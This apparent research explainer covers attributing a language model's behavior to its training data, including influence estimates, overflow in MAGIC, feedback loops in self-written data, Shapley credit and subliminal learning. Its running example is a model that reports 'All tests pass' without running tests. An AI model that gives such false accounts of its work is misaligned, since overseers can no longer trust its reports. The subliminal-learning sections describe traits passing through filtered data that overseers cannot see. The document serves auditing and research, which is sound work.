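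To test the scores, they removed one example from one step, repeated the rest of training as recorded, and measured the change in loss on test examples. This is the fixed-log counterfactual for a single example. The table gives the rank correlation between the scores and the measured changes:

| Model | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifier | 10⁻³ | 0.08 | 0.21 |
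| Small digit classifier | 10⁻⁵ | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.197 | 0.342 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

For the two language models, matching the influence estimate to the training optimizer roughly doubled the correlation. When Deng and colleagues trained the digit classifier with plain gradient descent instead, SGD-influence did better. At a learning rate of 10⁻³, its correlation was 0.71, compared with 0.05 for AdamW-influence. The gain evidently comes from matching the optimizer rather than from AdamW-influence being a better formula in general.

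The Llama results are less encouraging than the best correlation suggests. The model trained for only 64 steps (512 examples in minibatches of eight), fewer than in a single update of the running example. The learning rate was still warming up when training ended, so it never reached the values in the table. At the lowest learning rate, the model must have changed very little, so a nearly linear formula should do well. At the highest, the correlation fell to 0.276 even in this short run.

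MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's method, has no optimizer mismatch, but it too treats the effect of removing an example as proportional to a derivative. Deng and colleagues did not test MAGIC.

### Why learning rate and distance matter

Once they had corrected for the optimizer, most of the remaining error came from this assumption of proportionality. A one-weight model shows how such an error builds up. Let the loss be *w*⁴/4, a bowl with a very flat bottom, so that the gradient is *w*³. One run stays at the minimum, *w* = 0, while a second run starts 0.5 away. The curvature at 0 is zero, so a first-order formula multiplies the difference between the runs by 1 at every step and predicts that it will remain 0.5 forever. In fact the second run slides slowly toward 0, and this is the difference that remains:

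| Learning rate | After 100 steps | After 16,300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The prediction is nearly right in the top left cell and wrong by a factor of about 25 in the bottom right cell. Each step adds a small error proportional to the learning rate, and the errors accumulate.

The prediction's accuracy also depends on the size of the initial difference. If the difference had been 0.01 instead of 0.5, 98% of it would remain after 16,300 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, close to the prediction. A formula may therefore be accurate for one example but not for a whole batch, which moves the weights much further.

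Deng and colleagues found the same pattern in digit classifiers. The error was larger at higher learning rates and smaller for examples used later in training. For the last few steps, the scores ranked the examples in each minibatch almost perfectly at all three learning rates they tried.

The GPT-2 results suggest that lengthening the run lowers the correlation more when the learning rate is higher. Doubling the number of training passages lengthened the run from 48 steps to 96. The correlation then fell from 0.67 to 0.33 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, but only from 0.81 to 0.79 at 10⁻⁵.

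#### Estimating the error without retraining

Deng and colleagues also derived a rough estimate of the error in each example's score. Let Δ be the estimated shift in the weights at some later step, and H the Hessian at that step. For each weight, the new error is roughly proportional to

η · ( ‖Δ‖² / √v + (HΔ)² / v )

where (HΔ) is the change that the shift causes in that weight's gradient. The first term reflects curvature that varies from place to place, as in the flat-bottomed bowl. The second comes from AdamW's division by √*v*. Both terms are quadratic in the shift, so doubling the shift quadruples the error. Adding up the errors from all later steps gives a total for the example.

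The calculation uses only the original run and needs one extra product with the Hessian per step. In four tests on digit classifiers, with 4,992 examples each, its rank correlation with the true error was between 0.83 and 0.89. Operators can use it to identify which scores to distrust, but it does not correct those scores. The version that Deng and colleagues tested also assumes that an error stays the same size after the step that caused it, which is doubtful over thousands of steps.

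#### Looking only a few steps ahead

Another experiment used the scores to select data while a digit classifier trained. Each score estimated an example's effect a fixed number of steps later. Looking 5 steps ahead worked best at a learning rate of 10⁻², 10 steps at 10⁻³ and 25 steps at 10⁻⁴. Looking further ahead should in principle lead to better choices, but past these points the extra error seems to have outweighed the extra information. Someone selecting data can look fewer steps ahead, but the operators can't, because 163 updates separate batch 37 from the model they want to explain.

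### A derivative that overflows

Exact derivatives can fail over long runs too. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models from scratch on equal parts web text and arithmetic, then used MAGIC to find which training text their arithmetic ability came from. The training data included problems that multiply and then add, but none that add and then multiply. After 30,518 training steps, a model with 86 million weights solved 189 of 200 test problems of the unseen kind, such as adding 45 to 7 and multiplying the result by 3.

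In this run, the derivative that MAGIC carries backward through training grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step. The largest number that the usual 32-bit format can hold is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. If the derivative starts at 1 and grows by 0.4% per step, the number of steps until it exceeds that limit is

ln(3.4 × 10³⁸) / ln(1.004) ≈ 88.7 / 0.00399 ≈ 22,200

At 0.5%, overflow takes about 17,800 steps. The backward pass would overflow with 8,300 to 12,700 steps still to go, so text from the first 27 to 42% of training would get no usable score. This is close to the observed results, in which 44.7% of the scores in one run and 25.3% in another were infinite or undefined.

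Shifts in the weights grow in directions of negative curvature, and after thousands of steps the fastest-growing directions dominate the derivative. At the rates in *MathaMAGICal*, the 16,300 steps after batch 37 would multiply the derivative by between 10²⁸ and 10³⁵. The score for batch 37 would fit in a 32-bit float but be useless for predicting how a log-probability changes.

A 64-bit format can hold numbers up to about 10³⁰⁸, so it would prevent the overflow, but the scores would still not be meaningful, because a derivative this large predicts the effects only of changes far smaller than removing an example. Fast growth also magnifies rounding errors. A relative difference of one part in ten million, about the precision of a 32-bit number, would become as large as the weights themselves in roughly 3,200 to 4,000 steps. Deng and colleagues found that rounding had little effect, but their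 runs were much shorter than that.

#### Clipping and damping

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues next tried clipping, which scales the derivative down whenever it becomes too large. They repeated the training run exactly and clipped only in the backward pass, so the model was unchanged. All the scores were now finite, but they hardly predicted the results of retraining. The LDS was 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another, each based on 12 retrained models, and neither was distinguishable from chance. This may be partly because clipping shrinks the scores of early text relative to those of late text.

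They also varied the small constant inside Adam's square root, which helps make training smooth, as Engstrom and colleagues found necessary. In short runs, a constant of zero gave unusable scores and 10⁻⁶ worked well. Over the full run, they found no value that both kept the scores stable and let the model learn. With 10⁻⁴ or more, the model solved none of the 200 problems.

### Where short windows succeed

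MAGIC did far better when Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues limited it to a short window of training. They started from a saved checkpoint of a model with 152 million weights, trained it for 100 more steps on new text, and attributed only what happened in those steps. They then removed a random 1% of the text and retrained from the same checkpoint, 48 times per window. Each window started at a different stage of learning:

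| Test problems solved at the start | Median LDS |
|---|---|
| 0 of 200 | 0.99 |
| 17 of 200 | 0.86 |
| 89 of 200 | 0.99 |
| 174 of 200 | 0.99 |

In the 86-million-weight model, accuracy fell quickly as the window grew. With 256 passages per minibatch, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 over 100 steps, 0.28 over 200 and −0.08 over 400. If the derivative grew at the same rate as in the full run, it was only five to seven times its original size after 400 steps, so the scores stopped predicting the effect of retraining long before they were close to overflowing.

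Minibatch size seemed to matter too. Windows with 512 passages per minibatch scored 0.97 to 0.99, while one with 64 scored 0.08. But the windows with 512 passages were only 25 steps long, and smaller minibatches generally meant more steps. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues did not run the combination that would separate the two effects, so 100 steps is not a general limit.

A simpler method failed even within the short windows. It multiplied each passage's gradient by the query gradient at the starting checkpoint, with no unrolling, and its LDS was between −0.08 and 0.21. Its rankings put arithmetic among the helpful text and web text among the harmful, which looked sensible enough that an auditor could easily have accepted them, but they did not predict the effect of removing that text. SOURCE might have done better, but it exceeded the study's 24-hour limit.

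#### Runs in which exact derivatives work

Derivatives can be carried through training without overflowing. Chen and colleagues carried exact derivatives through the training of a language model with 92 million weights, and Ilyas and Engstrom used derivatives to predict almost perfectly the effects of retraining a language model with 2 billion weights. But Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned a pretrained model, while Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues trained from scratch, which is when a model changes fastest.

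The 200 updates start from a pretrained model, as that fine-tuning run did, but are similar in length to the failed run. The operators can find out which similarity matters by carrying the derivative backward through their log and recording its size after each update. If it grows steadily, the scores of early batches are suspect. If it doesn't, the scores may still be wrong, and only retraining can confirm them.

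### Single passages and kinds of data

An attribution score may be accurate for only one training run. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues trained on identical passages in four windows that differed only in minibatch size, optimizer or damping. The resulting rankings of individual passages were almost uncorrelated (−0.01 to 0.09). Changing the seed had a similar effect. Even so, each ranking could predict the effect of removing text from its own run.

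These results are compatible because each run follows its own trajectory. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) reports the same instability in reinforcement learning, where attribution results for individual training responses flipped from one seed to another.

Patterns across kinds of data were much more stable. The arithmetic data came in four formats: worked examples, isolated facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, descriptions in words, and code. Across these changes in the run, worked examples and isolated facts were consistently over-represented among the passages with the most extreme scores. In one window, they appeared at 2.1 to 2.6 times their share of the corpus. Web text was consistently rare among the most extreme passages until the model had mastered the task.

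To check that the formats mattered, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues removed them one at a time and trained from the checkpoint where the skill first appeared. Without worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same number of passages at random. It solved 126 without isolated facts, 139 without code and 144 without descriptions in words. Formats whose removal hurt more also had larger shares of the extreme scores. But worked examples used the same layout as the test, so some of their importance probably came from the layout rather than the arithmetic.

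#### What this means for blaming batch 37

Operators can still use a score that holds only for one run to answer their question about θ₂₀₀, but it does not reliably predict what will happen if they delete batch 37 and repeat the whole process with new random choices. Deletion is more likely to help if the behavior comes from a feature that the examples in batch 37 share and few other batches contain, such as reports of tests that nobody ran.

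The operators could also group the scores by kind of example across all 200 batches, but they would have to look at both ends of the ranking. Worked examples were over-represented among both the most harmful and the most helpful passages, and their average score was close to zero, even though the model could not learn the skill without them. If examples about software tests filled both ends of the operators' ranking, that would mean the measurement is sensitive to such examples, not that they caused the false reports.

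### Influence that changes sign during training

The same example can help at one point in training and do harm at another. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) connects this to how neural networks often learn in stages, with fairly sudden transitions between them.

The Bayesian influence function measures influence without the Hessian. Starting from a checkpoint, a program takes many small random steps through nearby weights and records the loss on each example. If the losses on two examples tend to rise and fall together, training on one should help with the other. The function is the negative of the covariance between the two losses.

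The theory treats a transition as a mixture of two stages. Let *p* be the probability that the model is in the earlier stage, let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be the average losses on one example in the two stages, and let *b*₁ and *b*₂ be those on another. The mixture adds the following term to the average covariance within the stages:

p(1 − p)(a₁ − a₂)(b₁ − b₂)

Suppose the first loss falls from 2 to 1 in the transition and the second from 3 to 1. The term is 0.5 when the stages are equally likely and 0.095 when *p* is 0.95. If the covariance within each stage is −0.2, the total rises from about −0.1 to +0.3 and then falls back, so the two examples interfere with each other before and after the transition but help each other in the middle of it. This theory describes a probability distribution over weights rather than an actual training run, and Lee, Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the connection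 between the two is still incomplete.

The prediction held in a small network that learned the features of eight living things. The network first learned to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then individual species. The training example for "dog" helped it learn about sparrows while it was learning to recognize animals, but hindered that learning once it was separating mammals from birds. Retraining without the example showed the same pattern. Removing the example for only part of training had the largest effect when its estimated influence was at its peak.

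Measured influence between types of token changed during training in Pythia, a family of public language models with checkpoints from throughout training. Training on opening brackets initially helped the model predict closing brackets, and vice versa, but this influence turned into interference as the model learned to tell them apart. Influence among repeated sequences rose from about step 128, peaked around step 30,000 and then fell, in line with the known development of the mechanism that copies such sequences. These measurements did not involve retraining. In a separate experiment on a small language model, giving repeated sequences more weight sped up the formation of that mechanism most when it was done just as the mechanism began to form.

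Two nearly identical batches may have opposite effects at different points in training. An example that ends in "All tests pass" might at first teach the model the useful habit of finishing a task with a status report. Once the model has that habit, the same text might teach it to give the report without running the tests. An influence function evaluated at θ₂₀₀ would score both appearances alike.

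Unrolling distinguishes between them, but Lee, Smith and colleagues warn that opposite contributions can cancel when a method adds them up. An example that raises the measurement by 3 in one update and lowers it by 3 in another gets a total of zero. That total may be correct, but it doesn't show when the example mattered. This is a minor problem in the 200 updates, since each batch belongs to a single update.

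Transitions might also make estimates less accurate. In the 152-million-weight arithmetic model, the LDS was lowest in the window when the skill was appearing. But in the smaller model, it was low before the skill appeared and rose from there, so the evidence is weak.

### From one run to 200 updates

None of these studies traces a behavior back through hundreds of separate updates. The closest test comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model repeatedly acts, receives rewards and trains on its own recorded actions. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) attributed the final behavior of simulated walking robots to data from two consecutive rounds of training. Its best method had an LDS of 0.19 and 0.22 on the two tasks, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn. The robots collected new data after each removal, so this was a harder test than predicting the fixed-log counterfactual.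 For selecting data, *RL-IF* looked at most five rounds ahead. In a simulated moon landing, it also found actions that seemed harmful at first but improved the final result.

*Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) estimates the effects of whole training stages instead of single examples. A stage resembles one of the 200 updates more closely than an example does, but a typical model goes through only a few stages.

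Most differences between these experiments and the running example make the operators' task look harder. In the running example, 16,300 steps follow batch 37, compared with 64 in the Llama test and 400 in the longest arithmetic window. The operators' updates also use minibatches of ten, far smaller than any in the arithmetic experiments.

Starting a new optimizer for every update would add another difficulty. On AdamW's first step, *m* equals the gradient and √*v* equals its absolute value, so every weight moves up or down by the full learning rate, even if its gradient is tiny. Removing batch 37 could change a gradient from slightly positive to slightly negative and reverse that weight's entire step. A derivative cannot reliably predict such a jump. The jumps are small if the learning rate starts near zero in each update, but nobody seems to have measured their effect over 200 restarts.

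The operators' task is easier than the LDS tests in one respect. The tests required a method to rank random subsets whose effects were often tiny, while the operators only need to find one batch with a large effect. Suppose the other 199 batches have no effect and the errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 1. The largest of those scores would typically be about 2.7, so a batch with an effect of 4.0 would probably rank first. With a standard deviation of 2, the largest would typically be about 5.5, and a batch with no effect would probably rank first.

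This advantage disappears if no batch has a large effect. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (Ren, Deng, et al., 2026) distinguishes two ways new training damages existing behavior. In a collision, one or a few updates conflict strongly with what the model already does. In erosion, many weak conflicts add up. If each of 200 updates raised the log-probability of a false report by 0.02, the total would be 4.0, the same as the effect of batch 37, but removing any one batch would change almost nothing. A method with errors of 1 per batch would still rank some batch first, and the operators might blame that batch.

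Ren and colleagues also found that long training changes how strongly later examples affect the model, partly by reshaping the readout, the matrix that turns the model's internal state into scores for possible next words. The effect the operators measure for one update may therefore not apply to a similar update a hundred rounds later.

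## When the model writes its own training data

Unrolling, SOURCE and MAGIC treat batches 38 to 200 as fixed. In the running example, though, the model wrote those batches after update 37 had changed it, and some may contain false test reports because of that update. Batch 37 can therefore affect θ₂₀₀ through the text of later batches as well as directly through the weights.

### Two paths to the final weights

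Write update *k* as θₖ = U(θₖ₋₁, Dₖ), where U is the training program and Dₖ is the batch, which the model θₖ₋₁ wrote. Suppose for now that the batch changes smoothly when the weights do. By the chain rule, a small shift Δ in the weights before update *k* becomes

Δ_new = (Aₖ + Bₖ) Δ

Aₖ is the derivative of U with respect to the starting weights, with the batch held fixed. Bₖ is the derivative of U with respect to the batch, multiplied by the derivative of the batch with respect to the weights of the model that wrote it. The estimated effect of batch 37 on the measurement is then

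∇f(θ₂₀₀)ᵀ (A₂₀₀ + B₂₀₀) ⋯ (A₃₈ + B₃₈) (θ₃₇ − θ₃₆)

MAGIC computes the product of the A's exactly, SOURCE approximates it, and both leave out every B. Multiplying out the 163 brackets gives 2¹⁶³ terms, or about 10⁴⁹, and these methods keep only one of them. The other terms may still add up to very little, depending on how much the model's writing changes when its weights change.

*A Snapshot of Influence* (2025), which studies reinforcement learning, raises this objection to existing attribution methods, including TracIn. Earlier research on models whose predictions change their later training data made the same split. In *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021) divide the gradient into a term for the loss on the current data and a term for the shift in the data. Ordinary retraining follows only the first term, and in one of their examples it settles on a value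 twice as large as the best one. They estimate the second term by comparing the data produced by earlier versions of the model. This requires at least as many earlier versions as the model has weights, but the operators have only 200 versions of a model with 7 billion weights.

### Why sampled text is hard to differentiate

A language model writes by computing a probability for each possible next word and using a random number to pick one. Suppose the model gives "passed" a probability of 0.30 at some point in a test report, and the program writes "passed" if the random number is below that. If the number is 0.42, the program writes another word, and it still writes the same text if removing batch 37 lowers the probability to 0.25. If the number were 0.27, removing the batch would change the word and might change every word after it. The text stays the same for most small changes in the weights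 and changes abruptly at a few points, so its derivative is zero or undefined.

The probabilities do change smoothly, which makes it possible to differentiate an average over all the texts the model might have written. For any quantity *g* that depends on the text D,

d/dθ E[g(D)] = E[g(D) · ∇log p(D; θ)]

where *p* is the probability that the model writes D. A program can estimate the right-hand side by sampling texts, but the estimate is noisy. Suppose the model writes a false report with probability 0.1, and let the weight be the log-odds of doing so. The true derivative of that probability is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Each sampled false report contributes 0.9 and every other report contributes 0, so the standard deviation is 0.27, three times the derivative. Reducing the standard error to 10% takes 900 samples. The log contains one sample of each text, and the noise from each update would carry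 over into the next.

Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) made this approach work for a single generation of data in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*. One model paraphrased Wikipedia articles, and a second model trained on the paraphrases. A backward pass like MAGIC's scored each paraphrase by its effect on a chosen property of the second model, and those scores were used as rewards to train the first. This gave fine enough control that when GPT-2 trained on the paraphrases, the changes to one patch of its weights formed a QR code.

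Thrush and colleagues also prove that weighting each text's log-probability gradient by its attribution score closely approximates the true derivative, given smooth training, large minibatches and small learning rates. In their experiments, the scores worked when the second model trained with Adam and failed with plain gradient descent. But the second model started fresh each time, and no later model trained on its output. Nobody has shown that the approximation holds over even a few rounds of sequential training on model-written text, let alone 163.

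### The regenerated counterfactual

The regenerated counterfactual includes both paths. To build it, the operators return to checkpoint 36, skip update 37, and have the model write a new batch 38 using the original prompts, source material and filters. The model trains on that batch, writes the next one, and continues to update 200. Because text generation is random, each run ends in a different model, so the operators need several runs. They should also regenerate several histories from checkpoint 37. If they compared the runs that skip update 37 only with the recorded θ₂₀₀, they could mistake random variation in the recorded run for an effect of batch 37.

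A model with one weight shows how far the two counterfactuals can diverge. Let each update move *w* 10% of the way to the mean of the new data:

w_new = 0.9*w* + 0.1 × (mean of the data)

If the data are fixed, a shift in *w* shrinks to 0.9 of its size with each update. Now let the model write the data, so that the mean rises by *s* whenever *w* rises by 1. The factor becomes 0.9 + 0.1*s*. This is how much of a shift of 1 remains:

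| Later data | Factor per update | After 20 updates | After 163 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.00000003 |
| Follow *w* with slope 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| Follow *w* with slope 1.2 | 1.02 | 1.49 | 25 |

The answer to the fixed-log question is 0.12 whatever the slope, so this is the right number for operators who plan to retrain on the recorded batches. The 0.82 and 1.49 measure how different the model would be if batch 37 had never existed and the model had continued writing its own training data. Operators need this second measure if they want to know whether batch 37 started the behavior, or if they plan to restore checkpoint 36 and let the model continue from there.

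With a slope of 0.9, the two answers differ by 0.70 after 20 updates. That 0.70 reached the final weight through the text of the 20 later batches, so a fixed-log method credits it to those batches. After 163 updates, the method gives the last batch a credit of 0.018, about half a million times what it gives batch 37. Even a fixed-log method with no errors would therefore point to recent batches, although the shift began in batch 37.

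Analyzing the log further can't generally close this gap. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) proves that even the results of every possible replay do not, in general, determine the regenerated answer. The log doesn't contain what a model trained without batch 37 would have written. The operators of the 200 updates can find out by running that model. Cursor could not do this for Composer, because Composer's training data include the reactions of real users, who never saw the alternative model.

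### When feedback fades and when it grows

In the one-weight model, a shift fades if the slope is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) proves a more general version. Its standard example is a bank that charges a higher interest rate to a borrower it predicts will default, which makes default more likely. Let ε be the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the weights, γ the smallest curvature of the loss, and β a limit on how fast the loss's gradient changes with the weights or the data. If the bank repeatedly retrains to the optimum on its latest data, each round multiplies the distance between two versions of the model by at most εβ/γ. Retraining therefore converges if ε is below γ/β and may never converge otherwise. For the one-weight loss ½(*w* − *z*)², β and γ are both 1, so the threshold is 1.

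The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, whose loss is flat in many directions. Perdomo and colleagues show that unless the loss has a minimum curvature, repeated retraining can fail to converge, no matter how weakly the model affects its training data.

If a language model trains on an unfiltered sample of its own text, in the same context in which it wrote that text, the average gradient is zero because the probabilities of all possible texts add up to 1. This baseline corresponds to a slope of 1, where a shift neither fades nor grows, apart from random drift. Filters and prompts then move the slope above or below 1. A filter that favors confident test reports would amplify the behavior, and one that rejects unsupported claims would suppress it.

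*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) illustrates the difference with photographs of health workers who look alike, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors. A model that always picks the more likely label will label everyone a nurse, so the next training set is more skewed. If the model instead samples labels in proportion to their probability, the ratio stays at two to one. In the paper's text experiments, toxicity and repetition grew over successive rounds, but much less when the model sampled its text than when it searched for the most probable wording.

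Adding fresh human data limits how much the model's bias can grow. Taori and Hashimoto show that if each round adds *m* human examples and *k* model-written ones, and the model's bias never exceeds that of its training data by more than δ, the total increase stays below δ(*m* + *k*)/*m*. With 20 human examples for every 80 from the model, the limit is 5δ. In the 200 updates, *m* is zero, so the result gives no limit.

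OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes what was probably a loop of this kind in released models. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward intended to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, which scored answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its uses of "goblin", but the habit also spread to other answers. OpenAI suggests that rewarded answers went back into fine-tuning data and reinforced the habit, and a search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing the words. OpenAI doesn't report a training run without the reused answers, so outsiders can't tell how much the loop contributed.

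### Redundant and joint causes

A model that repeats its habits from batch to batch will tend to produce several near-identical causes of the same behavior. One batch may also make the model more likely to learn from a later one. Leave-one-out scores can mislead in both situations. For example, if batches 37 and 90 were each enough to teach the behavior, removing only one would leave the behavior in place, so neither batch would appear to matter.

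*Data Shapley* (2019) proposes dividing credit with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing the proceeds of a joint effort. As batches are added one at a time to an empty training set, each can change the measurement that the set would produce. A batch's Shapley value is the average change it makes, taken over all possible orders of adding the batches. The values of all the batches always add up to the total effect.

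Suppose that only batches 37 and 90 matter, and that together they raise the log-probability of a false report by 4. They could do so in several ways:

| Case | 37 alone | 90 alone | Leave-one-out (37, 90) | Shapley (37, 90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 4 | 4 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 4, 4 | 2, 2 |
| 37 seeds 90, later text fixed | 1 | 3 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| 37 seeds 90, later text rewritten | 1 | 0 | 4, 3 | 2.5, 1.5 |

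When either batch is enough to produce the effect, leave-one-out gives both a score of 0. When both are needed, it gives each the full 4. The Shapley values are 2 and 2 in both cases, which seems fair, but operators can't tell from them whether a repair requires removing both batches, as in the first case, or only one, as in the second. Using leave-one-out and Shapley values together distinguishes the two cases.

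In the last two rows, batch 37 teaches the model a weak habit, and the model then writes false reports into batch 90 that strengthen the habit. If the text of batch 90 is held fixed, batch 90 gets most of the credit. If the model rewrites its later batches, removing batch 37 also removes the false reports from batch 90, so batch 37 gets the larger score under both leave-one-out and Shapley values. Switching between the two rules therefore doesn't settle which counterfactual to use, and the operators have to choose it separately.

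Self-generated data also dilutes Shapley credit. Suppose the habit spread from batch 37 to all 163 later batches, and any one of the 164 was enough to sustain it. Each batch would get 4/164, or about 0.02. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) calls this unfair to the people who created the original data, and proposes a version that accounts for which data derive from which. One way to do this is to count only the orders in which the original comes first. Batch 37 would then get the full 4 and its copies nothing. But in the third row of the table, the same rule would give batch 37 only 1 and batch 90 the other 3, because it credits the later batch with whatever it adds.

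*Absolute Shapley Value* (2020) points out that exact Shapley values can require a trained model for every subset of the data, which for 200 batches means 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, models. The usual shortcut is to sample random orders, but even one order requires training on one batch, then two, and so on up to 200, a total of 20,100 updates. That is slightly more than it takes to leave out every batch in turn, and a reliable average needs many orders.

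### Subliminal learning

In the example, batch 37 contains visible false reports, but the later batches that carry the habit forward may not. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through text unrelated to that trait, and named the effect subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, follow the original design closely. They give one model, the teacher, a standing instruction saying that it loves a certain animal. The teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers, such as 378, 232, 489, 550. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. A fresh copy of the same model, the student, trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers without seeing the instruction. The researchers then ask the student 50 different questions about its favorite animal, 100 times each. When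 the teacher's animal was the wolf, the share of answers that mentioned it rose from 8.9% in the original Qwen model to 50.4% in the best student trained with that model's usual instructions.

#### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student started from the same model, and generally not otherwise. They explained it with a theorem whose core is short. Let both models start from θ₀, and let Δ be the shift that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by

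η JᵀJ Δ

The inner product of this step with Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which is never negative. To first order, the student therefore never moves against the teacher's shift, whatever the inputs are about. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different and the argument no longer holds.

The same effect appears in a small image classifier. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a network with one set of outputs for recognizing handwritten digits and another "ghost" set with no task. The teacher and student start from the same weights. The teacher trains on digits, while the student learns only to copy the teacher's ghost outputs on random noise, yet the student picks up some ability to recognize digits.

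Self-updating models meet the condition automatically, since successive versions of one model write the data and are trained on it. In the fixed-log replay, the operators skip update 37 and train checkpoint 36, which lacks the habit, on batches 38 to 200, which were written by closely related versions that had it. The replay could therefore restore part of the habit even if none of those batches mentions a software test, so a small fixed-log effect is weak evidence that a skipped batch was harmless.

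#### What later studies changed

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested whether the shared start is really necessary. They trained many students from the Pythia and OLMo families on filtered numbers and measured the probability of the teacher's animal as the next word. They counted the students that scored higher than every control student:

| Teacher and student | Students above all controls | Median increase among those |
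|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

In these models, a shared start makes transfer far stronger, though transfer can happen without one. The Pythia students often trained for so long that their general language ability suffered, so the effect sizes may not carry over to ordinary fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues also found that the same text can affect different versions of a model differently. Training on numbers from a teacher based on one mid-training checkpoint changed later checkpoints more than it changed that checkpoint.

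Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that a single direction in the model's internal activations carries most of the trait. Removing this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer, and undoing the change along the matching direction in the student removed more than half of the acquired behavior. Some effects of adding a steering vector, including on which numbers the model writes, are specific to that model, which would explain why other models learn so little from those numbers.

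Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it vanished when they trained all the weights instead of a small LoRA adapter, and Blank and colleagues concluded that it needs an adaptive optimizer such as Adam. Tang and colleagues produced it without LoRA or an adaptive optimizer in a model with 160 million weights, so neither is strictly required, but the effect might not be strong in a large model trained that way.

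The choice of test prompt can hide the trait. Nief and colleagues trained one student with an instruction naming it ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that instruction, but in only 0.9% under an instruction naming it Qwen. An operator who checks each version with a single prompt could easily miss such a trait.

### When reading or searching the batches fails

OpenAI could search for "goblin" because the habit was the use of a word. In the number experiments, the filter has already removed everything that a reader or a keyword search could find. There may be no particular example that caused the transfer. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with independent random draws that matched only how often each number occurred. In Pythia models, this preserved 40 to 92% of the transfer, so much of the signal was in the statistics of the whole batch. In OLMo models,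 it preserved only 5 to 36%. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which shuffling or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal, so the signal's location in the data seems to vary from model to model.

The trait that appears in the student may also differ from the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student sometimes picks up a related trait, such as a preference for a similar color, more strongly than the teacher's own. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher only supplies probabilities or scores for each word. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that harmful tendencies still transfer this way. A log of such updates would have to include the probabilities or scores, because the text contains no trace of the teacher's influence.

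Attribution methods don't rely on what a text is about, so they might identify influential examples that a reader would miss. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested this on three models with 1 to 7 billion weights and three animals for each. They scored the number sequences, trained new students on the highest and lowest tenths of the ranking, and repeated each run ten times. For the Qwen model and dogs, the top 30% of the sequences ranked by EK-FAC produced the full effect, but the ranking was much less useful for the same model and elephants. For three of the nine combinations of model and animal, the difference between the top and bottom tenths was indistinguishable from zero.

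Scoring individual tokens worked better than scoring whole sequences, possibly because a few informative tokens are scattered over many examples. The best signal came from "divergence tokens", the roughly 10% of tokens where teachers with different favorite animals would have written different numbers. Finding them requires several alternative teachers, though, and someone must guess which traits to give those teachers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) notes that existing methods for preventing subliminal learning also require knowing the trait in advance. Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent explanation for why EK-FAC succeeded in some settings and failed in others. They tested a single round of training, without a chain of later batches.

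### Tracing behavior through generations of synthetic data

No published study appears to have traced a behavior back to individual examples through several generations of self-written data. One of the closest studies, *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), uses models that make predictions from tables and train on synthetic data, with a record of how a program generated each training task. The researchers can check an attribution by removing tasks and retraining. They found that a link in the records, an effect under retraining and a stable attribution score are related but different things. However, the trained model does not influence the program that generates its training tasks.

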